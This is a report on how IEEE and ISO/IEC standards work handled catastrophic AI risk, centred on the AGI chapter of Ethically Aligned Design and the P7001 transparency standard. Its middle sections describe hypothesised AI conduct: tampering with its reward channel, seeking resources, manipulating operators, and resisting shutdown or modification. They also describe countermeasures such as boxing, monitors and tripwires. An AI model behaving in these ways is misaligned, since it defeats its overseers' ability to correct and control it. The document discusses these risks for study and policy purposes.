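# Why catastrophic AI risk largely stayed outside international technical standards, 2016 to 2024

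## How technical standards are made, and three explanations for the gap

A technical standard is a document that lets people make, test, describe or manage something the same way every time. Standards specify the size of a shipping container, the signals a laptop exchanges to join a Wi-Fi network, and the routines a company follows to keep its customers' data safe. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that the main international bodies share, defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus.

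Two bodies led the work on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2024. The first is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose standards arm is best known for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The second is JTC 1, a committee on computing that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up together in 1987. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) reports that JTC 1 had produced about 3,000 standards, from programming languages to the JPEG image format. JTC 1 created its AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017.

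Both bodies wrote about terminology, bias, transparency and the management of everyday risks. They wrote very little about AI causing a catastrophe, though well-known researchers were warning of one throughout those years. The IEEE's early guidance on AI ethics, Ethically Aligned Design, gave the subject a chapter, but few later documents gave it comparable attention. Understanding why requires knowing how a standard is made and who can add to its content.

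### Why voluntary documents matter

ISO and IEEE standards are not binding in themselves. Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sorted standards by what makes people adopt them. Firms follow some standards because they benefit from doing so. A phone is worth more if it can call every other phone, so manufacturers that have agreed on a protocol keep to it without supervision. Other standards, such as those on pollution, impose a cost on each firm for everybody else's benefit, which gives each firm a reason to drop out. Someone outside has to check on the firms and reward the ones that comply, often through certificates from an independent auditor.

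Standards can spread even when certification is expensive. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. Cihon conceded that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and expected even less from standards where there is no customer scrutiny. On this view, a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to get one.

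Governments supply much of the outside pressure to follow standards, in ways described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Public agencies can require compliance from contract bidders, and courts can use standards to judge whether conduct was reasonable. Lawmakers and regulators can also cite standards. The US workplace safety regulator often refers to documents from the American National Standards Institute, and the European Union has its own standards bodies write "harmonised" standards to support product law. These standards give firms a clear way to satisfy EU law, though firms may comply in other ways.

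World trade rules also encourage regulators to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member state that regulates a product should generally start from the relevant international standard, and may not depart from it as a disguised way of keeping imports out. A voluntary standard can therefore become close to law in many countries at once. However, regulators who rely on standards can cite only what a committee has agreed to write.

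### The ISO/IEC route

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented in a joint committee by one national body with a single vote. A national body that commits to working actively in a committee is a participating member (P-member), while one that only follows the work is an observer (O-member). Under the *ISO IEC Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), the rulebook of the joint committee ISO/IEC JTC 1 late in the period, a standard goes through a series of drafts and votes.

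A standard begins with a proposal, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, certain outside organisations or the management of ISO and IEC. The P-members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and enough of the countries in favour name experts to do the work. At least four countries must do so in a committee of up to 16 P-members, and at least five in a larger one. A subject that is not yet ready for this process, such as an emerging technology, can enter the programme as a preliminary work item by a simple majority vote. It then has no target dates, and under ISO's rules it lapses after three years if it has not advanced.

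Experts in a working group write the first drafts. Once the text is ready, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and the national bodies have eight weeks by default to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. Most of the argument over content happens at this stage, which repeats until the committee gives up or the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus.

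Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take in all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide case by case whose opposition is "important" enough to count. They must try in good faith to resolve an objection that qualifies, but they do not have to succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

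All national bodies then vote for 12 weeks on the draft, now called the enquiry draft, and ISO obliges the committee's P-members to take part. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If 40 countries vote yes or no, eleven noes are enough to stop a draft, and some of the eleven may come from countries that did not help write it. A no vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. If the text still needs technical changes, the committee usually sends out a final draft for a second vote, which lasts eight weeks and has the same thresholds. Otherwise the text goes straight to publication. Committees plan for the whole process to take 18, 24 or 36 months.

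Outside organisations can join as liaisons if two-thirds of the voting P-members agree. Liaisons cannot vote, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 treats their comments the same way as a country's. Only not-for-profit organisations qualify, so a company that develops AI has to participate through its national body or an association that represents it.

ISO/IEC (2026) has since replaced these rules with a single edition for both organisations, in force from 5 October 2026 according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). The new edition keeps the same thresholds for accepting new work but sets a stricter time limit of 24 months for a preliminary item to become a proposal.

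The published document need not set any requirements. A requirement is something a user must do to claim compliance. Drafters mark requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, so an auditor can certify the organisation against it. A technical specification may also contain requirements, and committees use it for subjects still under development. A technical report gives information, such as a survey of the state of the art, and may contain "no requirements, recommendations or permissions".

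Technical reports are also easier to publish. P-members can start and approve one by simple majority, with no enquiry vote in between. A topic that could never get the two-thirds committee vote needed for a requirement might still be included in a report, because no reader has to act on it.

### The IEEE route

Individuals, not countries, vote on standards at the IEEE, though for some projects the voters are companies and other organisations. Work can begin well before anyone knows what there is to standardise. In a programme called Industry Connections, volunteers meet to discuss a new field and may publish papers or suggest projects. Ethically Aligned Design came out of one such initiative. These papers are not standards and need no ballot, so they can range widely.

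Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a standards committee needs the Standards Board's permission to develop a standard, which it requests by submitting a Project Authorization Request. Without one, formal work must stop six months after the first meeting, or twelve months with an extension. An approved project gets a number, which starts with P until the standard is published, and a four-year deadline that the Board can extend. A working group then writes the draft in meetings open to all interested parties.

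When the draft is ready, the committee assembles a balloting group. Anyone with an interest can join by paying the fees for voting rights. Members classify themselves in categories such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and abstentions must stay below 30%. To pass, the draft needs approval from at least 75% of those who vote yes or vote no with an explanation. The drafters must consider each comment, explain any rejection, and send unresolved objections back to the whole group, whose members can then change their votes. Anyone may also comment without a vote for 60 days after the ballot opens.

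IEEE SA treats consensus as achieved once a draft has reached 75% approval and gone through the required rounds. At ISO and IEC, by contrast, the chair of a joint committee has to judge whether an objection matters before the formal votes begin. Once an IEEE draft passes 75%, however, new comments must concern the parts that changed, the parts those changes affect, or objections already raised. Drafters can defer any new topic raised at that point to a future revision.

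The IEEE also grades its documents by strength. A standard in the strict sense contains requirements, a recommended practice describes preferred procedures, and a guide lays out options.

### What people meant by catastrophic AI risk

In 2016, people who raised catastrophic AI risk mostly meant a scenario in which a future system far more capable than people pursues a badly specified goal and its makers can no longer correct it or switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the argument widely known, and Cihon still cited it in 2019 as the reference for threats to human existence. The early documents use its vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at roughly human level across most tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one well beyond it. An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently ruin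 its prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes any harm on the scale of a society or the world. By 2024, people who used the term also meant deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon or attack the computer networks a country depends on. They were often talking about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models that already existed. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in November 2023, covered both misuse and loss of control and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A standards document from the later years can therefore address part of the risk without covering superintelligence.

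### Three explanations and what each predicts

The mandate explanation is that the committees left out catastrophic risk because it was not their job. A project at ISO or IEC has to fall within the committee's agreed scope, and ISO/IEC asks the proposer for a "substantial case for the market relevance" of new work, although the justification may also describe benefits to society. In 2019 Cihon described ISO's AI work as aimed mainly at market efficiency and the IEEE's as aimed at ethical concerns. If mandate is the cause, the topic should stay out even when its advocates attend the meetings and bring good evidence. It should appear in organisations with a wider brief, such as government agencies with a duty to protect the public. Inside the IEEE, it should do well in open discussion but disappear around the point where somebody has to write a project authorisation. A change of brief, such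 as a law that calls for a standard on the subject, should bring it in.

The explanation from standards of evidence is that committees accept only what they consider technically established. Standards bodies generally expect anyone who wants to change a draft to argue on technical grounds, as Cihon observed, and the ISO/IEC rule on unexplained no votes reflects the same expectation. In 2016 nobody could test a superintelligent system, because none existed. If this explanation is right, the topic would enter standards in parts, as tests for each part were published, regardless of who was on the committee at the time. Help with cyberattacks, which testers can measure in existing models, would enter before loss of control over a system that no one has built. Committees would soften the wording of speculative passages or move them to technical reports and preliminary work items.

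Another possible explanation is participation. Cihon found the leading AI research organisations that shared these concerns "conspicuously absent" from standards work in 2019. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to several barriers to taking part: membership fees, drafts that outsiders usually cannot see, finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds, and a shortage of people with the right expertise who do not already work in industry. If participation explains the gap, catastrophic risk should enter standards work when its advocates join and fade when they leave. Two working groups in the same organisation, under the same rules and in the same year, should produce different texts depending on who takes part, and the wording that survives should resemble what the advocates asked for.

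The causes can affect one another. Mandate can shape participation, since researchers who worry about catastrophe may stay away from a committee whose scope looks wrong for them. A committee of product engineers may also want the kind of evidence its members are used to. The most informative cases are therefore those in which only one of the causes changed. For example, if advocates joined a group whose scope was already fixed and the evidence was much as before, a change in the text would be evidence for the participation explanation, and an unchanged text would be evidence against it.

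A published standard that doesn't mention catastrophic risk fits all three explanations equally well, since the committee may have ruled the subject out of scope, found the risk unproven, or never heard it raised. Comments and earlier drafts can show which happened, but ISO and IEC drafts are seldom public, so for some documents the finished text is almost the only evidence.

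## IEEE Ethically Aligned Design: the chapter on superintelligence, 2016 to 2019

In December 2016 the IEEE released Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 136-page draft on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, for public comment. It included a seven-page chapter of advice on keeping AI systems safe once they match or exceed people at most tasks. Version 2, published a year later, had a longer chapter on the subject, but the First Edition of 2019 had none. Because the IEEE published all three texts, outsiders can see that the subject was included and later dropped, which is rarely possible in standards work.

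### How the subject got in

The initiative behind the document began in early 2016 under the IEEE's standards association. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory who co-chaired one of its committees, wrote in *Ethically Aligned Design* (Robohub, 2016) that the IEEE's international reach especially pleased him, since most earlier efforts had been national. By December more than a hundred people had joined, most of them from North America and Europe.

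Eight committees each wrote a chapter on subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons. Each chapter listed "issues" with some background and "candidate recommendations". The initiative chose the word "candidate" so that nobody would take the advice as final.

A committee with an unusual subject faced few obstacles, because members did not have to reach final consensus before publication and being listed on a committee did not count as endorsing its text. The IEEE's general counsel reviewed all of Ethically Aligned Design, but it was not a code of conduct or a policy statement, and a notice in capital letters stated that it was not an IEEE standard.

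The committee on AGI and ASI listed six members. One co-chair, Malo Bourgon, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from doing harm. The other, Richard Mallah, ran advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics, a data software company, and directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The remaining members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley; Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked; and Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville. None listed a leading AI developer as an employer.

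People with similar concerns also served elsewhere in the initiative. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons and sat on the executive committee that led the project. Two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worked on the general principles. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, served with Bourgon on a committee about building human values into machines. In its acknowledgements, IEEE thanked MIRI and the Cambridge centre for their work on AI ethics.

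The committee drew heavily on its own field. The chapter's notes cite 18 papers, essays and books, not counting encyclopedia entries, a news article and an organisation's home page. Committee members had written or co-written six of the 18. Bostrom wrote three more, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote or co-wrote another three. Little in the chapter would have surprised someone who already knew the technical literature on AI safety.

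This is good evidence that participation explains how the subject entered the document. The initiative gave a chapter to a small group of specialists, whose text closely followed their own research. The IEEE also had to be willing to create such a committee, and the open format let it do so without committing the organisation to anything. Shared vocabulary may have helped. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported the alignment of AI with human values as a key tenet of the whole document. Most of the committees used "aligned" for systems that respect a community's values and rights. The AGI chapter used the word more narrowly, for systems whose behaviour serves the interests of the people operating them.

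### The two technical issues

The committee's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The committee started from the objective function, the formula that scores a system's performance and that the system tries to maximise. If the formula leaves out something people care about, a system can score well while doing harm. A weak system that exploits such a gap is usually only a nuisance, but a stronger one can find more gaps and do more harm through them.

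The committee took examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and colleagues had published earlier in 2016. A system might take control of the channel that delivers its reward and get a high score without doing the task. It might fail when conditions differ from those in training, a problem called distributional shift. Or it might try harmful actions to learn what they do. Engineers could already study small versions of all three problems.

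The committee also used a more speculative argument, from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a switched-off system usually can't reach its goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself whatever its makers had asked for, unless its objective discouraged this. In 2016 the argument rested on reasoning about idealised agents.

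In response, the committee set five goals for every AI research team. One was to contribute to research on the problems Amodei and colleagues had described and to related work. A paper it recommended, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was about a robot that has to learn what a person wants by observing the person's behaviour. Another goal was to make systems transparent, so that operators can follow their reasoning. The committee wanted enough theory behind this to know that a system would stay safe after a sudden gain in ability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world.

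The third goal was to build secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems, including ways to isolate them from the outside world ("boxing"). The fourth was to make systems fail gracefully when they receive hostile inputs or unfamiliar data, or when their capabilities change unexpectedly.

The last goal was corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues had introduced in a 2015 paper. A corrigible system does not resist when its operators shut it down or modify it, and ideally helps them if that is difficult. A system designed to maximise a factory's output would have an incentive to prevent shutdown, because shutdown would reduce output, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. If its designers add a reward for being shut down, it may have an incentive to provoke a shutdown. Soares and colleagues examined ways to make a system indifferent to whether it is shut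 down and found none that met all their conditions. The committee also cited Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who had shown in 2016 that systems using some standard learning methods could be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption.

The committee asked teams to "contribute" to or "work to" achieve the first four goals, but told them to "ensure" corrigibility. It therefore used the firmest wording in the list for a property that nobody yet knew how to guarantee in a highly capable system. This made sense as research advice, but it would have been hard to turn into a requirement in a standard because an auditor would have had no accepted test for it.

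The second issue was that safety may be difficult to add late in development. The committee compared AI development with evolution, which produced brains by keeping whatever worked slightly better. This made brains hard to understand, and rebuilding one so that it could be trusted with unchecked power would be a very large engineering task. Much of modern machine learning also proceeds by small improvements, and the committee expected systems made purely that way to be hard to align. Because changing methods halfway through a project may be difficult, the committee advised teams to start with a method that would produce a system they could align.

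The committee's other comparison, aimed at programmers, was with the C language. Its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. This was elegant and saved memory, but it also made it easy to write programs that copy more text than the available space can hold, which lets an attacker overwrite neighbouring memory. Decades later, such buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities. The committee thought C's designers might have avoided the problem if they had considered security from the beginning.

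The committee's rule of thumb was that a dangerous system should be "safe by design", meaning that if everything goes to plan, the precautions around it should turn out to be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators fails this test even if restrictions on its actions stop it from succeeding. The committee wrote that teams should still use boxes, monitors and tripwires, but only as a backup. Engineers in other industries would recognise the preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it. Applying it to AI is harder because it depends on knowing what incentives a trained system has.

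### Review boards and the common good

The two remaining issues concerned the people and organisations that develop AI. Researchers would face increasingly difficult ethical questions, including whether some AI systems, or the simulations they run, might have moral weight. Researchers might also be too optimistic about their own projects. The committee recommended that organisations trying to build very capable and autonomous systems set up review boards like those used in medicine and social science. It named Google DeepMind and Lucid AI, a Texas company, as firms that already had them.

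The committee said that a board should consist of impartial experts from different fields and follow a project from its start. It also said that the organisation should decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system performing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly, or failing to be corrigible. These triggers were the part of the chapter closest to the language of a standard, because an organisation could write them into a procedure and an outsider could check whether it had. The committee did not say how large a jump in performance should trigger a review, or how anyone would detect a failure of corrigibility.

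The AGI chapter also called for less outside control than some other parts of the document. The committee on research and design methods wanted an independent, internationally coordinated body to check products against ethical criteria, and pointed to a proposal for an algorithm regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. In the AGI chapter, developers would set up the boards themselves. The AGI committee did recognise that relying on a developer's good intentions was a weakness, and it recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team".

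The fourth issue was that future systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. The committee thought this could bring great prosperity but saw no guarantee of a good result. It wanted researchers to share safety work freely across companies and countries, and to be able to warn the wider field about poor safety practices in their own laboratories without fear of retribution. It was more cautious about sharing other AI research, because published results can also help people who would misuse them. It cited Bostrom's work on the strategic effects of openness and advised weighing the risks of disclosure against the benefits.

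The chapter ends with what Bostrom called the common good principle, that developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. In its opening summary, the committee extended the principle to any highly capable AI that could transform the world. It urged researchers to adopt the principle, but proposed no way to establish which ideals are widely shared or to deal with a developer who ignored them.

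The chapter's main text does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". The committee wrote that behaviour could become "increasingly dangerous" and that small defects could have "a very large impact". "Catastrophic" appears only in the chapter's notes, in the title of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that contains an essay by Yudkowsky. Elsewhere in the document, a new committee on emotionally responsive machines warned of a "catastrophic loss of individual human autonomy".

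Several of the chapter's sources discuss human extinction directly, so the committee evidently chose or accepted milder language for an audience of engineers, though the published version does not show which. Extinction was already missing from the text before the public commented on it. Readers of the chapter alone would have learned that advanced AI could go badly wrong on a large scale, but not that some of the writers it cited thought everyone might die.

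The AGI committee also never asked the IEEE to write a standard on these issues. It addressed nearly all of its advice to research teams and the institutions that employ them. It wrote that review boards would ideally follow industry-wide or field-wide standards or best practices, and suggested that these might come from groups like the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had founded in 2016. The IEEE hoped to draw new standards from the document, and by December 2016 it had already approved three projects, on ethical design processes, transparency and data privacy. But the committee's research agenda and norms contained little that a standards working group could use directly.

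### Version 2: a longer chapter and a more doubtful introduction

The public could comment on Version 1 until March 2017, and the initiative's members met in Austin, Texas, that June to consider the responses. IEEE said the draft drew more than 200 pages of feedback. When Version 2 appeared in December 2017, IEEE reported in the executive summary that the initiative had grown to several hundred participants on six continents.

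After the first round of reader comments, the initiative kept the chapter on AGI and ASI, which grew from seven pages to ten.

The introduction to the subject changed more noticeably. The executive summary of Version 1 listed the AGI chapter fourth of eight, between research methods and personal data, and stated without qualification that unintended behaviour becomes increasingly dangerous as AI systems become more capable. In the overview of Version 2, IEEE moved the subject to a group called "Future Technology Concerns", referred to it as "Alleged" AGI and attributed the warning to "some theories".

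Each of these changes distanced the IEEE somewhat from the claim. "Future" suggested that engineers could leave the matter for later, although the second issue the committee raised in 2016 was that waiting might make safety much harder to achieve. "Alleged" cast doubt on whether AGI was a real category, and "according to some theories" presented the danger as the opinion of one school. Someone who read only the overview would have come away with a weaker message than someone who read the chapter.

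The softer wording fits the explanation that catastrophic risk did not meet standards of evidence. It was also partly accurate, because the prediction that powerful systems would seek resources and resist shutdown rested on theory in 2017. But the hedge applied to the whole subject, including problems such as distributional shift that researchers could already reproduce in ordinary systems.

The introduction to the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* describes the capacity of technical systems for autonomy as "alleged", which may reflect a wider dislike of language that treats machines as minds. It also refers to "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'" and asks engineers to reflect on the images and symbols attached to it. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, noticed that the document avoided the term AI. The initiative had originally put "Artificial Intelligence" in its own name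 and later replaced it with "Autonomous and Intelligent Systems". People who worried about exaggerated talk of thinking machines could have objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" without having any view on whether a powerful system might cause a disaster. Still, the AGI committee's argument depended on treating future systems as agents that pursue goals, and the rest of the project was becoming more suspicious of that view.

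The IEEE asked for public comments again and published them in *EADv2 Feedback*, standardizing only the font and spacing. The submissions show what commenters wanted, but not how the committees or the IEEE's own reviewers responded.

### The First Edition: eleven chapters and an acknowledgement

The First Edition, published in 2019, is 294 pages long, more than twice the length of Version 1. According to Tech Monitor, the IEEE described it as three years' work by thousands of experts. None of its eleven chapters is about AGI or superintelligence.

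*Ethically Aligned Design* explained the omission in its acknowledgements. There IEEE thanked the committees on AGI and ASI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality headsets), whose chapters it had been unable to include "for timing reasons". It described their work as ongoing and said the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

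The front matter of the First Edition covers some related subjects. Its list of current warnings about AI includes risks to the security of critical infrastructure and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". One of the eight general principles is that creators of autonomous and intelligent systems should guard against "all potential misuses and risks". The summary of the law chapter calls on governments and industry to identify the decisions that should never be delegated to a machine, and to adopt rules that keep them under effective human control.

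A developer could apply any of the eight principles to a catastrophic risk, but none of them requires it. The concern with human control, for instance, appears in a passage about who is legally responsible when a system causes harm, whereas the AGI committee had asked whether people would still be able to correct a system that had a reason to resist them. The principle on misuse is broad enough to include helping someone build a weapon, but it gives developers no reason to single out that danger. The 2016 chapter's review triggers have no counterpart in the principles.

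### Why the chapter was missing

The IEEE's explanation is plausible. Volunteers wrote these chapters in their spare time, and a large project with a publication date will leave out whatever is not ready. But the AGI committee had published a ten-page version more than a year earlier, and the acknowledgements do not explain what delayed the new one. The committee may have delivered late, it may have been slow to make changes that reviewers asked for, or reviewers may not have wanted the chapter at all, and an organisation could describe any of these as a matter of timing.

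The First Edition still lists Bourgon and Mallah as the committee's chairs, and Mallah as a member of the executive committee. This counts against the simplest version of the participation explanation, that the advocates had left. But participation could still have mattered in a weaker way. Six specialists had more influence among about a hundred participants than a similar number had among several hundred, and a small committee has fewer people to finish a revision on time. The list of chairs also doesn't show how much work they were still doing.

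Two other chapters were also missing, including the one on autonomous weapons. Its absence suggests that the IEEE did not remove the AGI chapter merely because the subject was speculative. Militaries were already using weapons with some autonomous functions, and the US Department of Defense had issued a directive on the subject in 2012. In Version 1, the weapons committee had also pointed out that no standards existed for verifying the design of such weapons, which is the kind of gap standards bodies exist to fill.

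Controversy would explain both of those omissions, since autonomous weapons divide engineers, companies and governments. It is a weaker explanation for extended reality, which raises questions about privacy and psychological effects but is much less politically contentious. The IEEE might have had a different reason for each chapter and used the same phrase for all of them, but without evidence of separate reasons, a shared delay is the simpler explanation.

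Being grouped under "Future Technology Concerns" was not enough to exclude a subject. Version 2 had put four subjects under that label, and one of them, affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotions), received a full chapter in 2019. The grouping may still have affected priorities, because all three missing chapters came from it and every other established subject was kept. An editor short of time might reasonably have finished the chapters on present concerns first. In that case, the chapters would have been left out for lack of time, but the IEEE's view of what was urgent would have determined which ones.

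The IEEE had also planned to reorganise the document by theme, which could have spread the AGI committee's material across other chapters. This is unlikely to be the cause, because the First Edition still followed the committee structure. Ten of the thirteen committees with a subject of their own have a chapter under roughly their own name, and the only other chapter introduces the framework.

A planned vote on the recommendations could have done more damage. The committees had offered only candidate recommendations in 2016, and a final edition needed a way to choose among them. A large group that included many people with no background in AI safety might well have rejected advice on corrigibility or rapid self-improvement. But a vote on individual recommendations would be more likely to shorten a chapter than to remove it entirely. The acknowledgements mention no vote, and they describe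 the chapter as unfinished, which would be an odd description if the members had rejected it.

The IEEE may also have left the chapter out because it hoped the project would lessen public fear of AI. A warning about machines resisting shutdown does not obviously serve that aim, and it might have seemed especially awkward in an edition intended as a reference work for governments and companies. But the IEEE had already published the chapter twice while pursuing the same general aim, and the committee's language was mild. The chapter could even have eased fear by presenting a frightening possibility as an engineering problem that people could work on. There is no direct evidence that anyone left it out to avoid alarming readers.

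The difference in status between the versions deserves more weight. Version 1 was a request for comments and said repeatedly that nothing in it was settled. The First Edition still did not state official IEEE policy, but the IEEE presented it as the consensus of a large community and offered it as guidance for standards, certification and law. The IEEE would publish the missing chapters only after they had completed review and it had accepted them. Claims that had been acceptable as one committee's contribution to a discussion now had to be acceptable as part of the IEEE's reference work. That would have been harder for a chapter whose main arguments rested on theory, and possibly for one on weapons too.

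On this reading, the case somewhat supports the explanation based on standards of evidence, mostly because of the hedging in 2017. It is weaker evidence about the role of mandate, because the chapter disappeared from a document that needed no project authorisation and set no requirements. The IEEE clearly did not consider the subject out of bounds, since it gave the committee space in two versions and was still offering to publish its work in 2019.

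The reviewers' comments would show whether the chapter was missing because the committee was slow or because the publisher was reluctant, but the First Edition does not describe the review. Either way, engineers and regulators who read the book in 2019 found no chapter on losing control of advanced AI in the IEEE's main statement on AI ethics. By then, working groups were already turning other parts of the initiative's agenda into standards.

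## The IEEE P7000 standards: which recommendations became requirements

Ethically Aligned Design and its contributors inspired eleven IEEE standards projects, numbered P7000 to P7010, which were under way by December 2017. Anyone could join the working groups for free. None of the titles IEEE listed mentions AGI, superintelligence or catastrophe.

Four of the projects concern personal data: privacy in general (P7002), data on children and students (P7004), data that employers hold (P7005), and AI agents that handle a person's own data (P7006). The others cover a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design (P7000), transparency (P7001), algorithmic bias (P7003), a formal set of concepts for ethical robots (P7007), nudging (P7008), fail-safe design (P7009), and measures of wellbeing (P7010).

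Some of these subjects overlap with the 2016 chapter on AGI. The AGI committee had asked for systems whose reasoning operators can follow, which is close to P7001, and for systems that fail gracefully, which is close to P7009. It had also worried that a system might manipulate its operators or mislead its makers because doing so would help it reach a goal. P7008 deals with a different kind of manipulation, in which a product's maker wants to steer customers. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), P7008 defined nudges as suggestions or manipulations "designed to influence the behaviour or emotions of a user".

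### P7001: transparency in levels

The IEEE authorised P7001 on 7 December 2016, the month it released Version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design. It published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 on 4 March 2022. In the purpose clause, IEEE (2022) traced the project to a recommendation in the general principles of Ethically Aligned Design, not to the AGI chapter.

The *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* covers robots, chatbots, medical diagnosis software and systems that use machine learning, along with the data used to train them. Its full scope statement, which appears under the same title in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, covers systems that could directly cause physical, psychological, societal, economic, environmental or reputational harm, without excluding catastrophic harm.

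*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained how the draft standard worked. Its lead author, Alan Winfield, had co-chaired a committee on Ethically Aligned Design, and he wrote the paper with twelve co-authors. It described five groups who need different things from a system: its users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, the drafters wrote a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. Each level describes a feature, and an assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it.

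For robots, the levels for two of the groups were roughly as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log holds sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
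| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log also holds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers supply tools for visualising the log |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good enough manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore thought a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and wanted assessors to report a level for every group. They recommended a separate ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs.

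Their worked examples show the hazards they had in mind. One is a fictional internet-connected robot teddy bear. A child might trip over it or become addicted to it, its batteries might overheat, and hackers might get into it. The other is a hospital vacuum cleaner, which needs a log of its high-level decisions but not of the reasons behind them, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a more capable system that learns would need a higher level of transparency. But whoever does the risk assessment chooses the level, and may never consider a disaster affecting a whole society.

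The drafters discussed how far ahead to look and decided to consider near-term advances and, to some extent, medium-term ones. Winfield and colleagues reported that the group had left aside more distant possibilities, such as AGI and machine consciousness, and said that a later revision could cover them when necessary. This is unusually direct evidence that a standards group left AGI out because its members thought it was too far off.

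The P7001 drafters wanted to stretch designers, so they went beyond what engineers could already do. Levels 3 and 4 for users exceeded the state of the art in robotics, and some of the other higher levels depended on ongoing research. The group was willing to require a feature that hardly anyone could build yet, as long as an assessor would recognise it. P7001 therefore does not fit well with the simplest version of the explanation from standards of evidence, that committees only write down what is technically established.

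An assessor can check that a robot answers the question "why did you just do that?" It is much harder to check that the answer gives the real cause, although the drafters' definition of transparency requires information that is honest and relevant to the causes. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks make this difficult, because people may be able to inspect every part of one without understanding what the whole does. They also cited research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so a convincing but false explanation could be worse than none for the AGI committee's purposes.

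The provisions for accident investigators are modelled on aviation, where investigations have helped make commercial flying very safe. Another limit is that this approach relies on accidents being small enough for people to learn from. Logs could still help prevent a catastrophe if investigators used them to study near misses, but they are not much use if the first serious failure is irreversible.

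### P7009: failing safely

P7009, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, looks like the closest match to the AGI chapter. According to its 2017 project request, systems that keep running after a malfunction can harm "users, society, and the environment", so developers and operators need clear technical criteria for safely ending a failed or compromised operation.

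Under its original scope, the standard would set a technical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms. It would explain how to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and how to improve a system that performed poorly. It would also help developers, users and regulators design these mechanisms in a robust, transparent and accountable way.

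The proposers expected about 30 active participants and planned to finish in October 2019, but the ballot did not open until November 2023. It closed in March 2024, the IEEE approved the standard on 20 May 2024, and IEEE (2024) gives 5 July 2024 as the publication date.

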